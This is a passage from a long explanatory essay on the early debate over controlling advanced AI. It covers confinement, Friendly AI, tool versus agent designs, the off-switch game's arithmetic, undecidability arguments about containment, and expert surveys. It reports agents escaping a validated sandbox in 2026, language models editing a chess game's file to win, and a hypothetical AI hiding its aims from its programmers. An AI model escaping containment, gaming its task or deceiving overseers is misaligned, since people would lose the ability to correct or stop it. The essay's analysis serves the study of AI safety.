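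If the systems turned out badly, people could leave them isolated or slow the simulation down while they worked on others. Chalmers hesitated to recommend switching the simulation off, since that would be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious. If the systems turned out well, people could remove the barriers one at a time, starting with limited communication. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers disagreed with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thought a confined AI should never be released. Chalmers argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

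AI companies have done nearly the opposite. They train today's language models on enormous quantities of human writing, which breaks the rule about outside information before any testing starts. They still use a weaker precaution, which is to test systems in an isolated environment, or sandbox. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. That sandbox had a limited connection to the internet, so the escape is stronger evidence against current practice than against Chalmers's ideal. But it shows that an imperfectly sealed sandbox can fail to contain systems well short of superintelligence.

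### Values with a guarantee

If containment can't be relied on, the alternative is an AI that people could safely release. Yudkowsky's version of this was Friendly AI. He wanted a proof that the AI would always keep its benign values, and that every AI descended from it would too. He asked for a proof because even a small chance of failure in each generation compounds. If each generation passes its values on intact with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that they are still intact after a hundred generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

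Chalmers called provable friendliness a sort of ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect that the first human-level or superintelligent AI would come about that way. Builders can write values directly into some kinds of program. If an AI instead develops through learning or simulated evolution, its builders control only the starting point, the learning method and what they reward. Companies now train models for good values in roughly this way, with no proof that the values will last. Good values might also be lost in a crisis, if saving the world meant building a powerful successor at once, without time to get its values right.

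Even values that seem safe can cause problems. An AI that values fulfilling human wishes might do so by changing what people wish for. One that values the same things people do could end up competing with them for those things. Chalmers preferred to start with emulations of human brains if possible, since their faults are at least familiar. Failing that, he suggested giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He called this "very far from foolproof". Hanson thought it was more important for machines to obey the law than to share human values.

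Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, went further in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and argued that a proof would not make a Friendly AI safe. He was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend giving money to Yudkowsky's institute. He imagined that the institute had an argument for its AI's friendliness that it considered airtight, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on and let it reshape the world.

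Karnofsky quotes Wei Dai, a commenter on the site where he published, who compares designing a "friendly" AI to cryptography. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and then find a mistake in the proof, or find that their formal definition of security left something out. This still happens after decades of practice, and "friendly" is much harder to define than "secure". Karnofsky adds that the AI's picture of the world might be wrong in some way that shows up only after it has changed a great deal. His underlying worry is that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

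The 90% is a guess, and Karnofsky admits he has no tight argument for it. But his objection identifies a real limit, since a proof can rule out errors in reasoning from the definitions but can't show that the definitions capture what people care about. In making his estimate, he also accepted a premise of the people he was criticising, that nobody could correct the AI once it was running. If people could still correct it, they could tolerate many errors.

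### Tools instead of agents

Karnofsky proposed that people build AI tools rather than agents. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Both an agent and a tool can start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it along with the likely results and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they can leave out the part that acts.

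Karnofsky distinguished a tool from a confined AI that answers questions, which has a goal of its own that people try to stop it from pursuing. Because a tool has no such goal, he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, though it might misunderstand a question. If it lacked data, it could report what to collect and why. He thought a very capable tool would help so much with making agents safe that earlier work on Friendliness might turn out to have little value. He also thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as one.

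Chalmers had considered AI of this kind two years earlier, as an internal constraint on abilities. He thought it might be a useful first step but would be unstable in the long run, because somebody would eventually build systems with goals.

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky the same year. He accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best choice, but denied that it was the obvious one or that it would make Friendliness research unnecessary. He argued that reporting a plan to people is harder than it sounds. Deep Blue's full explanation for moving a pawn would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction. So the programmers have to tell the tool how to choose an explanation that people can follow. If it chooses whatever makes people's beliefs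 most accurate, or whatever leads them to the best result, it is already selecting words for their effect on the reader, which brings back much of the problem of giving an agent the right goal.

He also disputed that software naturally advises people rather than acting on its own. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a trading program that places orders within microseconds leaves no time for a person to approve them. People leave out human approval whenever it is too burdensome or adds too little.

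Both look partly right now. General ability did not require anyone to write a utility function into the machine. Language models became useful for a huge range of tasks while doing little except producing text for people to read, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. But commercial models now also act as agents, and turning them into agents took surprisingly little. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic method, which is to make an agent by putting a language model in a loop where it keeps producing outputs and receiving new inputs. A guarantee about each output does not necessarily hold for the whole loop.

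Karnofsky foresaw that people might build agents to gain power quickly, which he attributed to "shortsighted greed", and he suggested security measures to stop them. But people built agents for a more ordinary reason, convenience, since an agent that books a trip saves more time than a tool that suggests an itinerary. Yudkowsky came closer to predicting this when he pointed out the burden of asking people. Tool AI has failed as a forecast of what people would build, but it is still an option for anyone willing to do the extra work. For example, a bank can have a model draft payments and require a clerk to approve each one. The clerk then has to read and understand them, and the further the model's abilities exceed the clerk's, the less reliable the approval is as a safeguard.

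### A machine to police the others

Even a perfectly safe design would not protect people from AIs built without it. In 2011, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans that would watch for and prevent other attempts to build such systems until people understood the risks better.

Chalmers took the idea seriously but objected that the nanny would lag behind the AIs it was supposed to police. A nanny is harder to build than an equally intelligent ordinary AI because it must also be able to guard. By the time somebody finishes a nanny at one level of intelligence, somebody else will probably have an ordinary AI at the next. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that countries could coordinate so well. If even one project broke away before the nanny was ready, the world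 could end up worse off than if nobody had tried.

How much the lag matters depends on who is ahead. If each level takes a year and the guarding takes an extra eighteen months to get right, the nanny's builders need a lead of more than eighteen months. The objection also applies to Friendly AI and any other safety feature that takes time to develop.

### The off-switch game

The proposals so far mostly try to remove doubt about what the machine should do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to make use of that doubt. They imagine a robot that aims only at what is best for a certain person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering some action and can do one of three things:

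- act at once, bypassing the person (for example by disabling its off switch);
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the off-switch problem as a game whose rules the robot doesn't fully know. Chance determines what the robot's action is worth. The person knows that value, while the robot knows only how probable each possible value is.

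Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Being switched off only meant lost games for the chess robot, but here it provides useful information, because the person presses the switch only when the action would have been bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

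People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring gives

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

If the person makes one mistake in ten, deferring is still worth 5. At *e* = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better to ignore the person. If the person decided by coin toss, deferring would be worth only 1. Sometimes we would want a robot to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

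A constant error rate is a simplification, because in the paper's own model people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who errs 27% of the time when an action is worth plus or minus 10 would err about 5% of the time when it is worth plus or minus 30. That would be reassuring if people could tell how much was at stake, which is less likely with a machine whose plans they don't understand.

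#### When the machine knows more

The figure of 0.4 is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the robot becomes 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10*e*, so it stops deferring once the person errs more than 10% of the time. If it is 99% sure, the limit is 1%. With equal amounts to gain and lose, the robot defers only as long as it thinks the person is less likely than itself to be mistaken.

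A machine's incentive to defer to its overseer comes from its uncertainty about what is good for people, which learning removes. A machine that knows far more than its overseer will therefore often have no reason to wait for the overseer's decision. If it really does know what is good for people, they may be better off when it overrules them, but they have still lost control. The dangerous case is a machine that is 99% sure and wrong, because it would see little reason to respect the off switch just when people most needed to use it.

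Designers could try to keep the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. But they also warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

They also list limits of the model. The robot makes only one decision, and the person's response is its only source of information about what the person wants. If it could learn this in some other way, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that the robot already aims at the person's good. A machine that was uncertain only about how to win at chess would gain nothing from learning what a person thinks of murder. The game therefore shows that a machine with the right aim doesn't need to know the details and will accept correction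 while it is suitably unsure of them, but it doesn't solve the problem of giving a machine that aim. The result is still an advance on earlier work by Soares and colleagues, which could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### Whether mathematics rules out control

Some researchers argue that no design could keep a superintelligent AI under control, because of a limit on what computers can calculate. The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can be right about every program.

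In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people. Given any program, one can build a second that runs it and afterwards does something harmful. The second program does harm if and only if the first one stops. A procedure that could always detect harm could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and takes the state of the world as its input, and they conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

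The argument depends heavily on how they define containment. They count a machine as contained only if it is stopped from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and allowed to act otherwise*. This requires perfectly sorting harmful programs from harmless ones. A gatekeeper who refuses every program fails, and so does one who admits only programs that have been proved safe, because some harmless programs will have no such proof. Both fail only by blocking harmless programs, which puts nobody in danger.

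A gatekeeper can refuse a program without knowing whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled, but the gatekeeper can turn it away regardless. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook whose entries a machine can check will list all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. A gatekeeper can still work from a checkable list that includes everything it is obliged to admit and nothing it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were not typical and came from an adversary. This is limited comfort if the programmer might be a hostile superintelligence, which could produce hard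 cases on purpose, but the gatekeeper can refuse those too.

#### Proving one program safe

The theorem leaves open whether people can prove that one particular program is safe. Mathematicians prove theorems even though no procedure can decide every mathematical statement. Kang and Kim explain how a short proof can cover infinitely many cases. It uses an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the bad event. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, people can prove without running it that it will never show an odd number, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.

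Alfonseca and colleagues tried to show how hard prediction is with "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. They noted that nobody had been able to establish whether about 40 machines with only five working states ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, even though no general procedure exists for deciding whether a machine stops.

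*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue for a stronger claim, that for any suitable formal framework, some systems are safe but cannot be proved safe within it. Builders will therefore have to pass over some safe designs, but not necessarily every useful one.

Melo and colleagues conclude that safety should be built into a system from the start, since nobody can judge an arbitrary system afterwards. Builders can start with parts they have proved safe and combine them in ways that preserve safety. In one example, a filter checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless substitute. The combination is safe by construction, provided that the model always finishes its calculation and the filter is right about what is harmful. For agents, whose loops might never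 end, they suggest a hard limit on the number of steps.

#### What a proof would depend on

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to proof and replied that proof methods work only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would need to take the whole world into account to help with epidemics or poverty. This is a serious engineering objection. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to people, and nobody knows an invariant that would prove that a network with billions of adjustable numbers behaves well. But research might reduce this ignorance, which has nothing to do with Turing's theorem.

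A proof would also leave some risk in place. Kang and Kim name four assumptions behind it: the proof-checking program works correctly, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the formal definition of "safe" matches what people mean, and the mathematical model matches the system that people switch on. Even the first can fail, since Lean, a widely used proof checker, recently had several faults that could let it accept a false proof. AI systems helped to find them. The last two assumptions are a more exact version of Karnofsky's worry about Friendly AI.

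It may be easier to prove that a sandbox is secure than to prove how the program inside it will behave. If the sandbox blocks every route to the outside, nobody needs to predict what the program will do, and for a small system people may be able to list the routes and check them all. Kang and Kim point out that this only replaces one statement that needs a proof with another, but the new statement is about something people designed and can keep simple. A secure sandbox still doesn't resolve the difficulty Chalmers raised, which is that people have to look at the program's results.

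Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking Turing's theorem doesn't apply to them, and every state a machine can reach could in principle be checked. This helps very little in practice, because a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are still confident, for practical purposes, that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They doubt such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the reason would have to be the machine's abilities and goals.

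### The limits of a right to switch off

Even if a machine never resists, people could still be unable to make good use of their power to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three difficulties for a simple off switch: distributed systems, human dependence and detection.

In practice, an overseer must detect a bad action before stopping it. The robot in the off-switch game announces its action and waits, so the person always knows which action to judge, but the overseer of a real system may have to find one bad action among millions of ordinary ones.

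A company can halt its own work, as OpenAI did when it paused the training of its strongest models for a time in 2026. But once copies of a model run on computers in many countries under many owners, there may be no single switch that stops them all. Each owner can stop only some of the copies, so stopping all of them requires reaching every owner and persuading or compelling them to comply.

Switching off an AI does more damage once people depend on it. Suppose a hospital leaves its scheduling, drug orders and bed allocation to an AI, and its managers suspect the AI is faulty. If switching it off would do 50 units of damage and leaving a faulty system on would do 1,000, they should switch it off as soon as they think the chance of a fault is above 5%. Some years later, the managers have the same legal authority and the AI has done nothing to protect itself, but the staff have forgotten how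 to manage without it, so switching it off would do 500 units of damage. The managers should now wait until they think a fault is more likely than not.

In Sienicki and Sienicki's view, people can hand work to machines without losing control, as long as they keep real decision rights, a substitute for the machine, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. For the hospital, that would mean paying for staff who can run the wards without the AI and having them do so from time to time, even though the AI does it better.

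## The case that the danger was misconceived

Several people in the early debate thought the pessimists had misdescribed the threat. Some expected law and trade to restrain AIs much as they restrain people, and others expected intelligence to improve a machine's values. A few denied that a program could have goals beyond its task. These objections don't form a single rival theory, since a program with no goals beyond its task wouldn't need law or trade to restrain it.

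### Law and trade instead of shared values

In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 blog post, Hanson argued that people should want much the same from machines as they already want from strangers whose values they can't inspect. A shopper needs the baker to sell bread and not steal, but doesn't need the baker to love humanity. While machines are only somewhat more capable than people, he argued, the best ones to have around are able, peaceful trading partners. Once machines are vastly more capable, people will be like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have little work to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their savings. Hanson thought people could do well in such a world if the machines kept the peace with them by the same law the machines used among themselves.

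Most of the argument rests on that condition. Suppose thousands of AIs with different owners and goals do business with one another. Each needs the others to honour contracts and respect its property. If one of them seized what people own, the others would have to wonder whose property was next, so they would have a reason to punish it even if they cared nothing for people. Nobody would have to write human values into a machine, which no one knows how to do, whereas courts have centuries of practice at deciding whether someone broke a contract. The argument doesn't require any AI to be good, but it does require that no AI be stronger than all the rest together. (That depends partly on how quickly one system could pull ahead, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed at length.)

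Hanson also thought the conflict between people and machines was a familiar one. In a reply to 26 commentaries on his 2010 paper, Chalmers summarises Hanson's comparison with conflicts between generations, in which the old want to keep power and the young want to take it over. Societies manage these conflicts through, for example, contracts in which the old pay the young to preserve certain loyalties. Hanson expected far more intelligent successors even without AI, because scores on intelligence tests had been rising by about three points a decade and cultures develop as well. Chalmers answered that this rate would add 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. He saw little reason to think economic and cultural growth would close that gap in the same time.

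His main objection was that a superintelligent machine would be overwhelmingly stronger than people, whereas the young have no such advantage over the old. People might have nothing to offer that outweighed what the machine could gain by not cooperating with them, and it might have little incentive to respect their legal system.

Economists' standard answer to the worry that people would have nothing to offer is comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is far worse at every task has something to sell. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 reports or do 100 repairs, while a person can write one report or do one repair. The machine gives up ten reports for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. The machine therefore gains by trading the person anything under ten reports for a repair.

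The machine might still prefer taking the person's resources to buying the person's labor. In the example it gains at most nine reports for each hour the person works, because the person won't do a repair for less than one. But the person also uses land and energy. If the resources that keep someone alive for an hour could run the machine for one extra minute, the machine could use them to write about 17 more reports. It then gains more by taking than by trading, unless something deters it from taking. Hanson expected law to do that.

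Law protects the weak only if someone strong enforces it for them. Chalmers points to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones, and this history is a problem for Hanson's argument. Settlers often kept up an elaborate law of property and honored contracts among themselves while taking land from people they denied the same protection. So the machines' need for law among themselves doesn't show that the law will cover people. Chalmers concludes that even Hanson's route depends on the AIs having values within an appropriate range. If so, law can supplement good values but can't replace them.

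Hanson's argument is stronger if the transition is gradual than if it is sudden. People own nearly everything at first. If machines entered the economy slowly, the deeds, debts and shares held by people and by machines would become thoroughly mixed, and it would be hard to cancel one group's claims without casting doubt on the other's. The argument also requires the AIs to be independent of one another. A million copies of one model are a single party if they share the same goals. Since a handful of companies train the most capable models, the number of AIs at work is a poor guide to the number of separate parties.

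### Whether intelligence improves values

The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, has roots in David Hume's view that reason only serves ends that come from elsewhere. Immanuel Kant thought instead that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers applied Kant's view to machines. If intelligence brings rationality, and rationality brings morality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would be far more moral than people as well as far more intelligent, and presumably benign.

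Reasoning does seem to correct some values. A person who thinks hard about why their own pain matters may come to find it arbitrary to ignore everyone else's, and a machine that can follow a long proof could presumably follow that argument too. But to be moved by it, the machine would need reason in Kant's sense, and skill at prediction and planning may not be enough for that. A Kantian can say that a brilliant fraudster is not fully rational, but a machine might not be fully rational either, and it could become powerful enough to escape control well before it became rational enough to be good.

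The Kantian view is a reason to expect a good outcome, but even if it is right, people might not stay in control. A supremely moral machine might conclude that killing billions of farm animals a year is a terrible wrong. If people told it to run the slaughterhouses, it might refuse and prevent anyone else from running them. Many moral philosophers would agree with the machine, but people could no longer correct or stop it, and their decisions would no longer take effect.

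Mark Waser, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion without relying on Kant. In papers from 2008 onward, he argued that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with other agents' help than against their opposition, so a far-sighted agent should adopt the rules that make cooperation possible. Waser roughly equated these rules with ethics, so in his view a machine that thinks through its instrumental goals will come to behave ethically.

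Two agents can do better by cooperating, even if neither likes the other, when they are likely enough to meet again. Suppose each gets 3 points a round as long as both cooperate. Either can cheat and collect 5 points once, but the other then retaliates, and the cheater gets only 1 point in each later round. If the chance of another round is always 90%, cooperating earns 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 points on average, while cheating earns 5 + 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 14. In this game, cooperating is better whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

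If the cheat is so strong that retaliation barely hurts it and it still gets 4 points a round, cheating is worth 5 + 0.9 × 4 ÷ 0.1 = 41. Cooperation is then never the better choice, however likely the two are to meet again, because the cheat does better in every round. The agent is no less intelligent than before and looks just as far ahead. Waser's argument has the same weak point as Hanson's, because his attractor needs a rough balance of power. Human beings mostly had that balance while their moral habits developed, but they would not have it with a superintelligence.

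A more modest hope is that machines would leave people alone because they would have no interest in them. A reader commenting on a post by Caplan quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another, as politicians are in other politicians and goats in other goats. He says people are much smarter than ants and don't exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes". But this means ants are safe only while they stay out of people's homes, and they have no say over where people build them. If a superintelligence treats people as people treat ants, they may well survive, but they won't be in control.

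### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, was trying to build a general AI himself and found the Singularity Institute's warnings exasperating. In October 2010 he published a blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The Scary Idea, as he defined it, was that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a design proven to be safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He complained that its supporters had never set out the full argument, so he reconstructed it in four steps:

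- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
- Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
- Once an AI reached a certain level it could well improve itself very rapidly, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Such a runaway would therefore probably end badly unless it began with a provably friendly AI.

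Goertzel answered the first step by saying that nobody picks minds at random. Builders design an AI, teach it and live alongside it, and he planned to do all three. He thought human values were sturdier than the argument implied, since they have changed a great deal over the centuries without collapsing. He thought a runaway was possible but very unlikely before a machine had plainly shown the general intelligence of a clever adult. That would leave time to experiment with early, childlike systems and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. He doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AI would be friendly.

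The institute's side replied that builders who don't choose an AI's goal at random can still fail to give it a good one, because in Yudkowsky's view only a small share of possible goals are good. Goertzel's remark about random minds does weaken arguments that go straight from "most possible goals are bad" to "this AI's goal will be bad". But it doesn't show how close careful builders will come to a good goal. Judging that would require evidence from real training, which nobody had in 2010.

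Goertzel took this up again in 2012 in a written dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. He countered Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with an "interdependency thesis", that intelligence and final goals depend heavily on each other in the actual world. He thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would have a goal as stupid as filling the cosmos with copies of a cartoon character. Both theses can be true, because Bostrom's is about which minds are possible and Goertzel's is about which are probable. The two men disagree about how much the mere possibility should worry anyone. Goertzel's thesis would be much more useful if it specified which goals go with high intelligence and why people could live with them.

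Goertzel gave his fullest statement after Bostrom's book, in a long review that shares its title, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015). He agreed with far more of the book than his 2010 post might suggest. He accepted that the gap between a superintelligence and a very clever person could be like the gap between Einstein and a mouse, and he expected less than 16 years to pass between a human-level machine and one that transforms the world. He also granted that the case for existential risk has "some logical foundation". His main complaints were that people in informal discussion turned arguments about how terrible the worst case would be into arguments that it was likely, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated every advanced AI as a reward-maximizer, a system that does whatever earns the highest score, and so took the faults of one design for faults of AI in general.

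The complaint about likelihood is sound, since neither Bostrom's thesis nor the theorems about seeking power predict what goals real systems will have. But people can have good reason to take precautions against something that is merely possible. Goertzel himself explains that, by Bostrom's reasoning, the risk deserves careful attention even if the chance that human-level AI is near is only about 1%.

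Goertzel preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence" to the picture of AI as a reward-maximizer. They describe an intelligent system as one that organises itself, keeps outgrowing its earlier purposes and develops in close contact with surroundings that are also changing. Such a system would be less likely to keep pursuing a foolish goal that harms everyone. Today's language models give this objection some support, because they first learn to predict text and nobody gives them a single score to pursue indefinitely. But Omohundro's argument doesn't require a pure reward-maximizer, since an agent with any sufficiently long-term goal has some reason to stay switched on. A mind that keeps outgrowing its purposes would also be hard to control, because the goals its builders approved may soon change. Goertzel welcomed the "wide-open, complex and uncertain" future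 he described, but people who want to be able to correct and stop their machines might not.

### Goals that stop at the edge of the board

Jan Broersen, who led the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. He also makes the more radical claim that, strictly speaking, no existing AI has goals. In his view, people define the space of possible moves and the procedure for searching it, and only the people want to win. Hand-written rules, neural networks and simulated evolution are different ways of finding good strategies within that space, so none of them can take the program outside it. He accepts a program's "goal" as convenient shorthand, but only within that space.

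He is right about programs that search board positions. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. A program that chooses among them, then among the replies, can examine billions of positions without reaching an action such as copying a file. This is a stronger guarantee than most safety schemes of the early debate could offer, because it holds regardless of what the program is "trying" to do.

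A program could instead play chess by typing commands on an ordinary computer, and its possible actions would then be all the commands the computer accepts. One command sends a move to the opponent, while another opens the file that stores the position. If the program counts as a win whatever that file records as a win, editing the file is as good as checkmate, and the program can find this option without anyone adding "cheat" to a list of moves. Some language models have tampered with a chess game in much this way. The program can also read the list of running processes, which includes the one that could shut it down. Broersen's principle still holds, because the goal has meaning only within the search space, but that space now includes the shutdown process.

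Responsible Intelligent Systems replies that Omohundro's argument begs the question. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it argues, nobody should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. This reply concedes a lot to Omohundro, because it accepts that a machine able to act in the world could treat a person as an obstacle to winning at chess.

Broersen also doubted that a completely general search space could exist. It would have to be infinite in so many respects, such as concepts, times and experiences, that he couldn't see how any program would manage it. Language models avoid this difficulty without solving it. They learn to suggest a plausible next step from human writing, which covers nearly everything people do, so nobody has to list their options in advance. Broersen's point is still good advice for builders, since a system that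 can do its job with a short list of harmless actions is safe with very little sacrifice. But customers want agents that can handle their files, email and payments, and those agents are useful because they can take so many different actions.

### Caplan's four answers

Yudkowsky once set out his case as four statements and asked which of them the economist Bryan Caplan denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He also agreed, without reservation, with the second statement, on instrumental goals. The statement was that a machine built to make paperclips would have reason to use people's atoms, and to hide its real aims from its programmers until it was nearly certain of winning.

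He disagreed with the third, which says that AIs might gain ability very fast or end up far ahead of people. He thought Hanson had won the argument about speed, and said in March 2016 that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years, when his younger son would be old enough to drive. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities well before the ten years were up, which suggests that he expected progress to be slower than it was, though it doesn't settle the argument about speed. He also complained that the statement mentioned only a "possibility", and wanted a probability with a date.

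Caplan disputed the fourth statement, that unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem. He argued that no creature, group or species is automatically nice, humanity included, so "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry. The argument holds only if there is a real chance that AIs will be *dangerously* un-nice. He found this plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he found these AIs no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. Because human error and passion have so often played a part in nuclear politics, the prospect of a larger role for AI made him slightly less worried.

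A reader challenged the post by pointing out that anyone who agrees a paperclip maker would have reason to deceive and destroy people has already agreed that a dangerous AI could come about by accident, without a wicked government. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that only probabilities matter. He declined to name a year because, he said, nobody has good knowledge of the timing, though he seemed to be planning for something between 8 and 40 years. He then asked which of three things Caplan believed: that a paperclip maker smarter than people would not be dangerous, that machines would not get much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one so un-nice except deliberately.

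The comparison with governments works only for machines of moderate power. A tyrant needs soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, who can desert, strike or rebel, and he eventually dies. A superintelligence that ran its own factories would not depend on people in this way. If machines never become that capable, Caplan is probably right that the people who own them are the greater worry. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about the third statement.

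### How opinion divided at the time

In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz, the society's president, chaired it with Bart Selman, and the members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Their report described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, but recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The organisers had chosen the members, and the report gave a general impression of their views without counting votes. It records what prominent people in the field were willing to say together, without showing how many of them had studied the arguments, few of which had reached academic journals by then.

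The commentaries on Chalmers's paper give a different impression. Of the 26, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly expected an intelligence explosion, some eleven that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were wholly sceptical. The other, on consciousness, appears in none of these groups. The fifteen in the first two groups were not all pessimistic, since the tally covers whether an explosion will happen, not whether people could control the result. Ray Kurzweil, a famous enthusiast for the prospect, is among the four. Only three of the articles dealt mainly with how people should handle such an event.

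The contributors all chose to write about this paper, and many had already published on the subject, so they hardly represent philosophers or AI researchers in general. Still, of the eight AI researchers among them, three were wholly in favour of the claim, three leaned towards it and two rejected it, which is close to the reverse of the AAAI panel's mood. By Chalmers's account, only three of the seven complete sceptics engaged with his argument in detail.

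Between 2011 and about 2012, Alexander Kruel asked 37 experts about the risk. According to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, most seem to have found it implausible that human-level AI would lead to human extinction. Kruel asked for the probability of extinction given "badly done" AI, meaning AI that could modify itself and nobody had proved safe. Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%, Tim Finin said 0.001 and Pat Hayes said zero, calling the whole idea ludicrous. Pei Wang thought it made little sense to talk of a probability.

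These people did not dismiss human-level AI itself. Among the 20 who gave full answers on timing, the median date for a 50% chance of it was 2035. A question about extinction also does not measure whether experts expect people to lose control. Michael Dyer gave the loss of human dominance a probability of 100%, but thought people could still avoid extinction, though only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. An expert could even give extinction a probability near zero and still expect people to lose control.

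Kruel picked the experts himself and published only the answers of those who replied. AI Impacts reproduces what it calls an arbitrary selection of the answers on extinction, and says Kruel asked each person "something like" the same question. So the interviews are a good record of what sceptical researchers thought, but a poor basis for calculating percentages.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a more systematic questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level machines, and put the chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at roughly one in three. These answers are much gloomier than those Kruel got in interviews from almost the same years. But "bad" covers much more than extinction, and two of the groups came from conferences on general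 AI and on the theory of AI, whose participants take the prospect of superintelligence more seriously than most.

### Larger surveys since then

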